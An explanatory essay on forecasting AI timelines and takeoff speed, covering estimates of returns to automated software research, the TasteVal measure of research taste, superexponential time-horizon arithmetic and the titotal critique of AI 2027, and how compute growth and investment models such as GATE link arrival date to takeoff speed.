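Chan and colleagues base their calculation on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research labour in three subfields of AI with the software progress that followed. They measured labour by the number of people publishing papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a slowdown.

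Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

This calculation uses a λ above 1, which is odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work should push λ below 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17, so how fast progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r.

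Chan and colleagues give further reasons to distrust the estimates. Computing power grew quickly in the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains at high compute than at low compute. If so, r would be lower on fixed compute. But the estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, and a smarter AI may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, both of which would make r higher.

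Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden reach a similar central value in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulate progress on fixed compute after AI has replaced each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They start from historical estimates of r, then adjust for scarce compute and for AI getting smarter. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they think it about 60% likely that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

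An r of 1.2 produces only mild acceleration, with each doubling taking at least 89% as long as the last if λ is no more than 1. Much of the speed in their forecast comes from the initial jump at full automation, which they estimate immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, an eightfold speedup that held steady would produce four years of overall progress in one year. An r near 1 is enough to keep the speedup roughly steady.

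They also let r fall as software approaches its physical limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated lab. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress does. The size of the initial jump can therefore affect takeoff as much as whether r is above 1. Chan and colleagues don't include this jump, and in their calculation progress takes well over a year to reach a similar speed.

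### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

These estimates describe a company whose AI already does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether today's AI is enough to make progress self-sustaining. It traces how a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency feeds back into further gains, measuring capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

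- A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- Each point raises the productivity of AI research by about 9%, judging by the speedups that engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. So 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6%.
- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. A 0.6% rise in research effort therefore yields about 0.6% more efficiency.

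An initial 1% gain leads to a further gain of less than 1%, so progress isn't self-sustaining. It would be if each point on the index raised research productivity by 15% instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the 9% figure is rising, and they don't rule out progress becoming self-sustaining soon.

Their conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. They assume algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. If that estimate is right and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below today's 9%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster input growth would imply a lower return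 and a higher threshold.

The AI Futures Model's condition has the same structure. The strength of the model's feedback is the taste slope divided by β, and it has to exceed 1, just as r does. The table gives the estimates on this common scale.

| Estimate | Feedback strength | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | 1.56 to 2.77 | Full automation, fixed compute |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | Full automation, no shortage of compute |
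| Forethought | 1.2 | Full automation, adjusted for scarce compute |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 0.79 | Full automation, gains from taste only |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.59 | Today's partial automation |

Some of the differences come from the questions asked. The lowest figure could be right for 2026 and takeoff could still accelerate later, because feedback gets stronger as AI takes over more tasks. The AI Futures Project and Forethought disagree more directly, since both describe a fully automated lab that is short of compute. Forethought treats AI progress as adding research labour, which keeps its value however much of it there is, while the AI Futures Project's calculation includes only improvements in research taste.

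### Measuring research taste

Until October 2026, forecasters had to set the taste slope by judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it directly with eight research tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. To separate taste from coding skill, the AI being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code.

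Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the AI needed. An AI that reaches the expert's score with half the compute has a multiplier of two.

Of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multipliers of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The multiplier now doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, compared with every 15.7 points before.

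Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, under which taste doubles about every 8 points. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median ASI date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of ASI before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. Because the taste slope matters mostly after the Automated Coder, most of the shift toward earlier ASI probably comes from a shorter takeoff.

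They call these results naive extrapolations, and caution is warranted because the faster trend is based on less than a year of models. The older trend, of one doubling every 15.7 points, would put the taste slope at about half of what Kokotajlo assumes, making a singularity less likely than in his runs. The substitution also assumes that skills the test leaves out, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as quickly.

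A second measure from the same experiment shows no acceleration. The *performance multiplier* compares final scores regardless of how much compute the AI used, and it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models therefore match the experts' results much sooner, but their final results have improved at the same pace as before. A taste-only singularity needs AI to keep finding improvements after it passes the human level. The compute multiplier is only an indirect guide to that, because it measures how quickly an AI reaches a reference score. To measure progress beyond the expert's score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units. But a model that ends far above Opus 5.0's score still gets the same compute multiplier as one that overtakes it at the same moment and then stops improving.

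Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted and found that every component already existed in the literature. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, as happens in real research, multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Some of their choices may understate AI's ability. For example, an average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, so the models might have done better with a comparable budget.

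This study also provides some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, while total cost rose 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, or no gain.

They then added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If AI does all the research, the feedback is self-sustaining for most of the values in Cunningham and colleagues' plausible range for the benefit of smarter AI researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. If experiments take more than about 30% of spending, it isn't self-sustaining anywhere in the range. The conclusion for a fully automated lab therefore doesn't carry over to the partly automated labs that come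 before it.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about how much compute limits software research with fairly little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers gave nearly as much progress as doubling both, high returns to software research would lead to an early arrival date and a fast takeoff. If most of the gain came from compute, high returns would still bring the date forward, but takeoff would be fast only if better research taste could make up for the experiments that limited compute prevents.

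## What does assuming superexponential growth do to both forecasts?

Assuming superexponential growth moves the arrival date earlier and shortens the time between milestones, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forecasters have mostly applied the assumption to time horizons, where it means that each doubling is easier than the last. The trend would therefore speed up even without the separate acceleration that comes from AI doing research.

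Suppose the first doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. The second then takes 3.6 months, the third about 3.2, and so on. The total time for n doublings, in months, is a geometric series:

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon becomes unbounded on a definite date. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes four months and the horizon is always finite.

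In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. The next table starts from 16 hours at the beginning of April 2026 and counts 167 working hours as a month and 2,000 as a year.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes 4 months | Date if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
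| One work-month | 3.4 | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| One work-year | 7.0 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| 100 work-years | 13.6 | October 2030 | October 2028 |
| Unbounded | Infinitely many | Never | August 2029 |

Assuming superexponential growth brings the one-month horizon forward by only six weeks, but it brings the 100-year horizon forward by two years. The time between the two therefore falls from 41 months under exponential growth to 18 months.

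Superexponential growth also makes the arrival date less sensitive to the time horizon a forecaster requires, because later doublings take less time. Requiring a horizon of 100 work-years instead of one for AI to replace programmers moves the forecast back 27 months on the exponential trend but only 10 months on the superexponential one.

The next table changes only how quickly the doublings shorten.

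| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Months until one work-year | Months from one work-year to 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| The same time | 28 | 27 |
| 5% less | 24 | 16 |
| 10% less | 21 | 10 |
| 15% less | 18 | 6 |

If a forecaster is unsure only about this rate, every earlier date comes with a shorter interval, so the rate moves both forecasts in the same direction. It affects the interval more than the date. Moving from the first row of this table to the last cuts the wait for the one-year horizon by about a third and the interval after it by almost four fifths, whereas doubling the growth rate of effective compute halves both.

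### Doublings measured in effective compute

The AI Futures Model applies this arithmetic to effective compute rather than calendar time, using a *doubling difficulty growth factor*, d. The AI Futures Project defines d in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). If the first doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, the second takes dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and subexponential, with each doubling harder than the last, if d is above 1. When d is below 1, the horizon becomes unbounded after τ ÷ (1 − d) OOMs. The project's median for d is 0.92, which puts that point at 12.5τ OOMs.

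The forecasters use effective compute because they don't expect the inputs to AI progress to keep growing at today's rates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says companies can't keep expanding their chip supply and research staff at the current pace for many more years unless AI has automated much of the work. If AI speeds up research, effective compute could instead grow faster.

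The calendar time for a doubling is the effective compute it needs divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. If each doubling needs 10% less than the one before, but growth in effective compute also slows by 10% each time, every doubling takes the same time. A trend that is superexponential in effective compute can therefore be exponential in calendar time.

Slower growth in compute also makes the date far more sensitive to d. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Thomas Kwa estimated for early 2026, and the horizon's first doubling takes four months, or 0.37 OOMs of effective compute. The table shows when the horizon reaches 100 work-years if compute keeps growing at that rate, and if growth falls to 0.4 OOMs a year after three years. Davidson expected growth of about 0.4 OOMs a year from human investment once the largest training run could no longer take a bigger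 share of the world's chips.

| d | OOMs from 16 hours to 100 work-years | Year, with steady growth | Year, with slower growth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 1.1 | 9.9 | 2035 | 2045 |

With d at 0.9, the horizon reaches 100 work-years before the slowdown starts. With d at 1, reaching it takes about 1.7 OOMs after the slowdown starts, and with d at 1.1 it takes about 6.5. Each of these OOMs takes two and a half years.

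The full model shows a similar spread. METR's Thomas Kwa noted that changing d could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential trend with an exponential one and kept his other inputs the same, which moved his median five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, his median was 2030, so much of the effect of d depends on how fast the forecaster thinks horizons are doubling now. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether to keep his other inputs fixed, because someone who believes in an exponential trend probably interprets horizon lengths differently and might require a different horizon for the Automated Coder.

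The choice between superexponential and exponential growth mattered less in the older *AI 2027* model. With median inputs, that model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028, 20 months later, under exponential growth. The older model exaggerated how much early AI would help with research, which probably brought both dates forward and narrowed the gap between them.

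Lifland now gives about 90% probability to superexponential growth and 10% to exponential or subexponential growth. But his range includes values of d such as 0.99, which differ little from exponential growth. In the calendar version of the arithmetic, making each doubling 1% shorter than the last cuts only about three months from the 54 needed to reach the 100-year horizon.

### Whether takeoff shortens too

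In the AI Futures Model, d has no direct effect on the time from the Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It helps set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the model doesn't use time horizons after that. As the previous section explained, takeoff then depends on how fast research taste improves, on β, and on the supply of compute. The bunching in the horizon tables shortens the time until the Automated Coder arrives and the intervals between earlier milestones, but not the stages that follow.

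It can still affect takeoff indirectly. If compute growth is going to slow, a lower d shortens takeoff by making the Automated Coder arrive earlier, so that more of takeoff falls in the years of rapid growth. In the example with slower growth after three years, the 100-year horizon arrives in late 2028 if d is 0.9, and the next OOM of effective compute then takes about 1.7 years. If d is 1, the horizon arrives in 2033 and the next OOM takes 2.5 years. Neither duration includes any help from AI.

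Research taste could work in the opposite direction, because AI that needs less effective compute to automate coding may have weaker taste at that point. In the example, lowering d from 1 to 0.9 lets AI reach the 100-year horizon with 2.2 fewer OOMs of effective compute. At the model's December 2025 median for the taste slope, AI's taste would then be about three and a half times weaker when coding was automated, and AI would take longer to catch up with the best human researchers. This effect disappears if the forecaster sets AI's taste at the Automated Coder milestone directly instead of deriving it from today's taste.

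Lifland gives a more general reason to expect the two forecasts to move together. He told AXRP that if companies fully automate coding within a year, doing so will have taken relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, which suggests that the remaining steps to superintelligence will also take relatively little. This doesn't follow from the arithmetic of time horizons. The model includes it as an assumed correlation between how quickly coding and taste improve.

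An unbounded horizon also falls well short of superintelligence (ASI) as the project defines it. An AI would have an unbounded horizon whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best human coders at every task length. Whether it counts as ASI depends on how large its advantage is, and on whether that advantage extends beyond coding to nearly all cognitive tasks. A forecaster can therefore expect unbounded horizons soon and still expect slow progress from there to ASI.

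The project doesn't expect every measure of AI to accelerate in this way. In Lifland's best guess, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a constant amount for each OOM of effective compute. Horizons accelerate only because they compare AI with people. So the milestones in the first table could arrive close together even while AI's underlying abilities improved steadily.

### Why horizons might become unbounded

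The main argument for a superexponential trend rests on the fact that a time horizon compares AI with people. An AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity within a finite number of OOMs, which no exponential trend can do. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", METR's original paper on time horizons, makes a similar argument.

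A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike AI is a finite system, so its horizon might rise from 10 years to 10,000 but would never be infinite. The project replied that this is true if difficulty is measured in absolute terms, such as the number of steps in a task, because some tasks would always be too hard. It is much less clear if the measure is based on people, since the AI only has to do what people can do, about as efficiently as they do it.

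To test this, Lifland imagines human coders sped up 100-fold. If their work were perfectly predictable, they would finish every task in time and have an unbounded horizon. Real coders sometimes choose a bad approach, but a 100-fold speedup gives them time for about 100 attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is above 80% when p is about 1.6% or more. With a million-fold speedup, p could be as low as 1.6 in a million for the same 80% chance.

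The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the coder can recognise a success. Both conditions are likely to be hardest to meet on the longest tasks, where the coder may work for years before discovering that a plan is wrong, and where a coder who lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Lifland considers it possible that success rates would fall below 80% on long enough tasks, which would keep the horizon finite, but he thinks this less likely. If the horizon became enormous but stayed finite, he finds it harder to say whether growth would be superexponential.

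Even if horizons eventually become infinite, we can infer little about when the acceleration starts. Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before AI surpassed people, then rise sharply. Lifland doubts that the change would be so sudden, and his second argument is a reason to expect it to begin earlier. Tasks of a minute or two mostly require specialised knowledge, which may differ from task to task. Long tasks depend more on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to nearly every long task and many times within each one, so an AI that learns them for a 100-year project already has most of what it needs for a 500-year one.

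The original version of this argument predicted that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each jump is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the prediction fits a d of 0.9. But the computational physicist who writes as titotal doubted that it holds for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples. The internet has far more tutorials and worked solutions for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur with a tutorial might finish a week-long coding job, while a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. If data is the limit, long horizons could be harder for AI to reach.

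Lifland's own intuitions don't quite fit the formula either. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his answers would imply for d. He expected substantial acceleration only once horizons reach weeks or months, and concluded that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was as simple and fit better. A curve closer to his estimates would stay nearer to the exponential trend at first and accelerate more later, so it would reach the one-month horizon later but take less time to get from there to 100 years.

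### The critique of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 titotal published a critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, and in all of those runs each doubling took 10% less time than the one before (d = 0.9). With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon became unbounded after 45 months, even before the model added any speedup from AI research.

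titotal pointed out that neither the present horizon nor the horizon needed for a superhuman coder appears in the formula for that date. A forecaster could start from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the horizon would still become unbounded after 45 months. AI would spend the first 44 of them getting to 15 minutes and the last one going from there to infinity.

In the full simulation, the starting horizon had some effect, because more than half the runs weren't superexponential. When a reader set it to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. Another critic, Peter Johnson, argued that the superexponential runs had effectively fixed the median. Lifland at first defended the results, noting that the medians varied, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

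The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* keeps the formula but changes how to apply it. Lifland argues that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In the 16-hour example, suppose the true horizon is eight hours. If the forecaster leaves the first doubling at four months, the horizon still becomes unbounded after 40 months. If the forecaster shifts the whole curve instead, the doubling from eight hours to 16 takes 4.4 months, and the horizon becomes unbounded after 44.4 months.

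This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, in which the first doubling would have to take about 16 years. It also means that a Monte Carlo simulation shouldn't draw the starting horizon and the first doubling time independently. The date still barely depends on the horizon needed for a superhuman coder once that horizon is long, because the argument for superexponential growth predicts that long horizons will be reached close together in time.

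The critique's other main objection was that past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two three-parameter formulas to METR's 11 data points, both growing faster than exponentially, and they fitted about equally well. One made the horizon infinite by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The project agreed that many curves fit, and that the recent speedup in METR's trend is weak evidence for a superexponential one. The project relies on the arguments about unbounded horizons and long-task skills, which it admitted it hadn't presented well in the original forecast.

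Titotal and Johnson found errors in the *AI 2027* forecast. Its code overstated how much partly capable AI would speed up research, and fixing this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. This fix, corrections for the other problems they identified, and a few smaller changes by the project together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

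Fixing the code also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve somewhat worse. The project attributes this to luck, since nobody had checked the model against past data before publication. By the time of the response, its forecasters thought they had given superexponential growth too little weight at 45%, even though their new model gave later dates overall. They also replaced the fixed 0.9 with a range of values.

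### What measurements could show

Kwa left superexponential horizons out of his eight-parameter model because he thinks the time horizon is "too poorly defined to nail down this parameter". His median for 99% automation is still 2032, so a forecaster can expect early automation without assuming superexponential horizons.

Several features of the measurement support his doubt. METR times only the people who succeed at a task, so the length of a task doesn't reflect how many people would fail. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, gives the example of a task that only one person in 10,000 can do, but that takes that person an hour. An AI that succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time has a 50% horizon of less than an hour, although it does far better than most people. Kokotajlo notes that METR seems to have used more skilled people to time the longer tasks,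 and that its curve-fitting method can occasionally lower a model's horizon when the model does strictly better on some tasks.

METR doesn't set a firm limit on the resources an AI may use. The AI Futures Project does, requiring AI to work as fast as a typical human coder and to use no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power. It therefore forecasts a slightly different quantity from the one METR has measured, though it expects METR's past figures to be roughly consistent with both definitions. It also uses horizons at 80% reliability, which are shorter than the 50% horizons METR usually quotes.

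METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Lifland suggests using these curves to test whether AI is approaching an unbounded horizon. If it is, the fall should become gentler as AI gets better at long tasks, until success stays above 50% or 80% at every length. When he spoke to AXRP, he thought this probably wasn't happening yet.

Distinguishing the two trends from horizon lengths alone will take longer. In the 16-hour example, exponential growth gives a horizon of 128 hours after one year and superexponential growth gives 167, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After two years the figures are about 1,000 and 6,600 hours, but by then a test would need tasks that take people months or years. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Kokotajlo thinks METR may have given up measuring horizons by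 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time.

The project's newer forecasts rely more on coding uplift. In the simplest version, described earlier, (uplift − 1) has a fixed doubling time, and the Automated Coder still arrives in the spring of 2028. An early date therefore doesn't require superexponential growth, and in that version the earlier milestones don't bunch together.

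## How do compute growth and investment link the two forecasts?

In both the AI Futures Model and METR's model, compute growth depends on the calendar year. It is fast until about 2029 and slower afterwards, so compute grows more slowly during takeoff if AI arrives late. But a developer that reaches the milestone later also has far more chips, which could make takeoff faster. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether takeoff requires new chips or can run on better software for the chips developers already have.

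### A schedule set in advance

In METR's model, Thomas Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold and staff doubles each year until 2029. Compute growth then drops to twofold in 2030 and declines steadily to 1.25-fold by 2058, while staff grows by 10% a year. After 2030, his compute path approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, because the world's supply would grow 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. The AI Futures Project later projected slower growth in compute and staff. That change alone made its forecast date for the superhuman coder about a year later.

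Slower compute growth lengthens takeoff in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does software efficiency, because research needs compute for experiments. The middle of Kwa's ranges, with β at 0.5, implies that software efficiency grows about fivefold a year before the slowdown, and that this growth slows gradually towards 2.7-fold a year afterwards. Multiplying by the growth in compute gives 13-fold annual growth in effective compute before the slowdown and 5.4-fold just after it.

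The next table applies this to a takeoff that needs three more OOMs of effective compute, roughly the distance from 50% to 99% automation of AI research at the fast end of Kwa's range. The calculation assumes that fast growth lasts through 2029 and that software growth adjusts immediately, and it leaves out any help from AI.

| Takeoff starts at the beginning of | Growth in physical compute that year | Growth in effective compute that year | Years to gain three OOMs |
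|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.6-fold | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| 2029 | 2.6-fold | 13-fold | 3.6 |
| 2030 | 2-fold | 5.4-fold | 4.2 |
| 2035 | 1.9-fold | 4.6-fold | 4.7 |
| 2040 | 1.7-fold | 3.8-fold | 5.5 |

A takeoff that starts in 2027 ends before the slowdown. One that starts in 2030 takes about 50% longer, but delaying the start to 2040 adds only another 1.3 years. Most of the correlation therefore comes from uncertainty about whether takeoff falls before or after the slowdown, and it is much weaker for a forecaster who is sure that AI will arrive after 2030. In Kwa's model, software growth takes a year or two to adjust, which would smooth the step at 2030, and help from AI would shorten every takeoff in the table.

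*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* links progress more closely to compute. Its model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. The drop from 2.6-fold to twofold growth cuts that rate by about a quarter, so each doubling of the horizon takes about 40% longer. Milestones defined by time horizons therefore arrive later and further apart. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithms is contestable, since it rules out a software explosion on fixed compute from the start.

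The pace of compute growth matters less in the fastest runs of the AI Futures Model, where better research taste speeds up progress by itself. In most of the December 2025 runs, research taste doesn't do this by itself, and the time to superintelligence depends more on how quickly new chips arrive. The model also can't represent AI speeding up the supply of chips, so Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project corrects for this by judgement. With his settings, the model gives a 43% chance that the step from the Automated Coder to ASI takes less than three years. He raises this to 60%, partly because he thinks even a year might be long enough for automated chip research and production to make a substantial difference.

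### How long compute can keep growing

Evidence from 2026 supports fast compute growth for a few more years. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so developers have customers for the output of more chips. In another newsletter that month, Josh You notes that the leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI may quickly raise their share over the next few years, after which further scaling "would require an economic transformation".

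This fits a path where compute growth slows once developers can no longer raise the share of economic output spent on AI, and it adds another link between arrival date and takeoff speed. If AI starts to transform the economy while that share can still rise, the extra output can pay for the next round of chips, and compute growth might never slow. If AI arrives later, compute growth will already have slowed when takeoff begins.

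Construction times also limit growth. Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known to Epoch AI when it wrote *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, needed about 300 megawatts. Scaling up another tenfold would require more than a gigawatt of power, and developers usually need several years to build at that size. Meta expects its Hyperion cluster to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting, while Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene in two years. Epoch AI's estimate is closer to the shorter time because developers build large sites in phases. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

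A takeoff that lasts less than a year would end before any large data centre begun at its start could open. It would have to run on chips that developers had already ordered, so the growth rate of compute during takeoff mainly affects slower takeoffs.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue to 2030. The most likely reasons for an earlier slowdown are changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as a shift in investor sentiment. This is compatible with Kwa's schedule, in which growth slows at about the same time, but that timing is still a judgement. If the slowdown came two years earlier, the step in the table would also come earlier.

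### When investment responds to expected returns

*GATE (2025)*, a model from Epoch AI, replaces the schedule with an imaginary planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner maximizes the total value of consumption over time, giving future consumption less weight. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and the remaining chips run the AI workers that do them. This raises output, which pays for more chips.

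The planner in GATE can't buy compute all at once, because the cost per chip rises with the speed of the build-up. By default, 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year. With both effects, growing the stock 1.5-fold in a year costs about six times the chips' ordinary price, doubling it about ten times, and growing it 2.6-fold about 15 times. The planner therefore starts building long before AI can use the chips profitably.

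*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's summary of the model, projects that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP before AI produces much value. That would be about 50 times the level when the summary was published. Within two decades, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even with cautious assumptions about research. During automation, the economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings put full automation in 2034.

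Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that GATE's best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI. The plan is so large because AI could do much of the work for which the world pays workers roughly $50 trillion a year, and starting even slightly earlier is worth a great deal. The default run also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Actual commitments were far smaller, with $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project among the largest. If investors keep spending less than GATE's plan, AI would arrive later than GATE predicts.

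In GATE, higher expected returns from automation bring AI's arrival forward and shorten takeoff. A lower training requirement, for example, raises those returns, so the planner invests more both before and during takeoff. Much of that spending comes before takeoff, so it probably affects the arrival date more than takeoff speed. In the Full Takeoff Model, investors increase their spending only after AI can do about 6% of tasks, so more of the effect comes near takeoff.

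GATE also builds in a correlation between arrival date and takeoff speed. Users set the effective FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance, in OOMs, between the largest existing training run and the compute needed for full automation. By default, the fraction is 0.55, the requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP and the largest run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the distance is 10.8 OOMs and the gap is 5.9. Lowering the requirement to 10³³ FLOP cuts the gap to 4.0 OOMs, and raising it to 10⁴¹ widens the gap to 8.4. Lowering only the requirement therefore leads to both earlier arrival and a shorter takeoff.

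An optional setting can have the opposite effect. It lets the planner doubt whether full automation is possible, for instance by giving a 50% chance that AI never gets past 30% of tasks. When Potlogea and Ho combined this doubt with an assumption that investors overlook much of the value of research, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The assumption about investors made little difference by itself. The doubt disappears once AI passes the 30% mark, so the planner then has reason to spend much more. Hesitant investors would therefore delay the early milestones, then speed up the rest of takeoff.

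GATE is of limited use for studying takeoffs that AI drives through its own research, because software progress in the model depends on how much money the planner spends on research, not on how many AI researchers the chips could run. Potlogea and Ho explain that for software to improve a thousandfold in a year in GATE, the whole economy would have to grow at an absurd rate, perhaps more than 1,000% a year. Epoch AI presents the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, useful mainly for their qualitative patterns.

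### Why a late takeoff could be faster

Kokotajlo doubts the correlation in the AI Futures Project's model because of accumulated compute and inefficient first methods. If those methods waste compute, AI could make large gains by finding more efficient ones. Better software takes effect faster than better hardware because, as *GATE* points out, it makes every existing chip more productive, while a better chip design helps only as companies buy new chips. If AI finds an algorithm that does the same work with a tenth of the compute, a developer with a large stock of chips can run ten times as much AI without waiting for a new data centre.

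In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects the transition from human level to superintelligence to take less than a year, mainly because of the amount of AI labour available for research. That amount depends on how much compute developers have, rather than on how fast the supply is growing. A late arrival could therefore shorten takeoff after human level, but lengthen it before then, because the slowdowns he considers before human level are more likely after a long wait.

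METR's simulations give another reason to doubt the usual correlation. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today, because automation adds coders faster than companies add chips. In those that reach it around 2035, compute per coder is about the same as today. Early takeoffs are therefore more likely to run short of compute for experiments.

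In Kwa's schedule, a developer's compute at the start of 2030 is 18 times what it was at the start of 2027. The multiple rises to about 490 by 2035 and almost 10,000 by 2040. If AI that can do all of a developer's research arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and each copy needs the same compute to run in either year, the developer can run about 540 times as many AI researchers, while its human staff grows only 2.6-fold over that decade.

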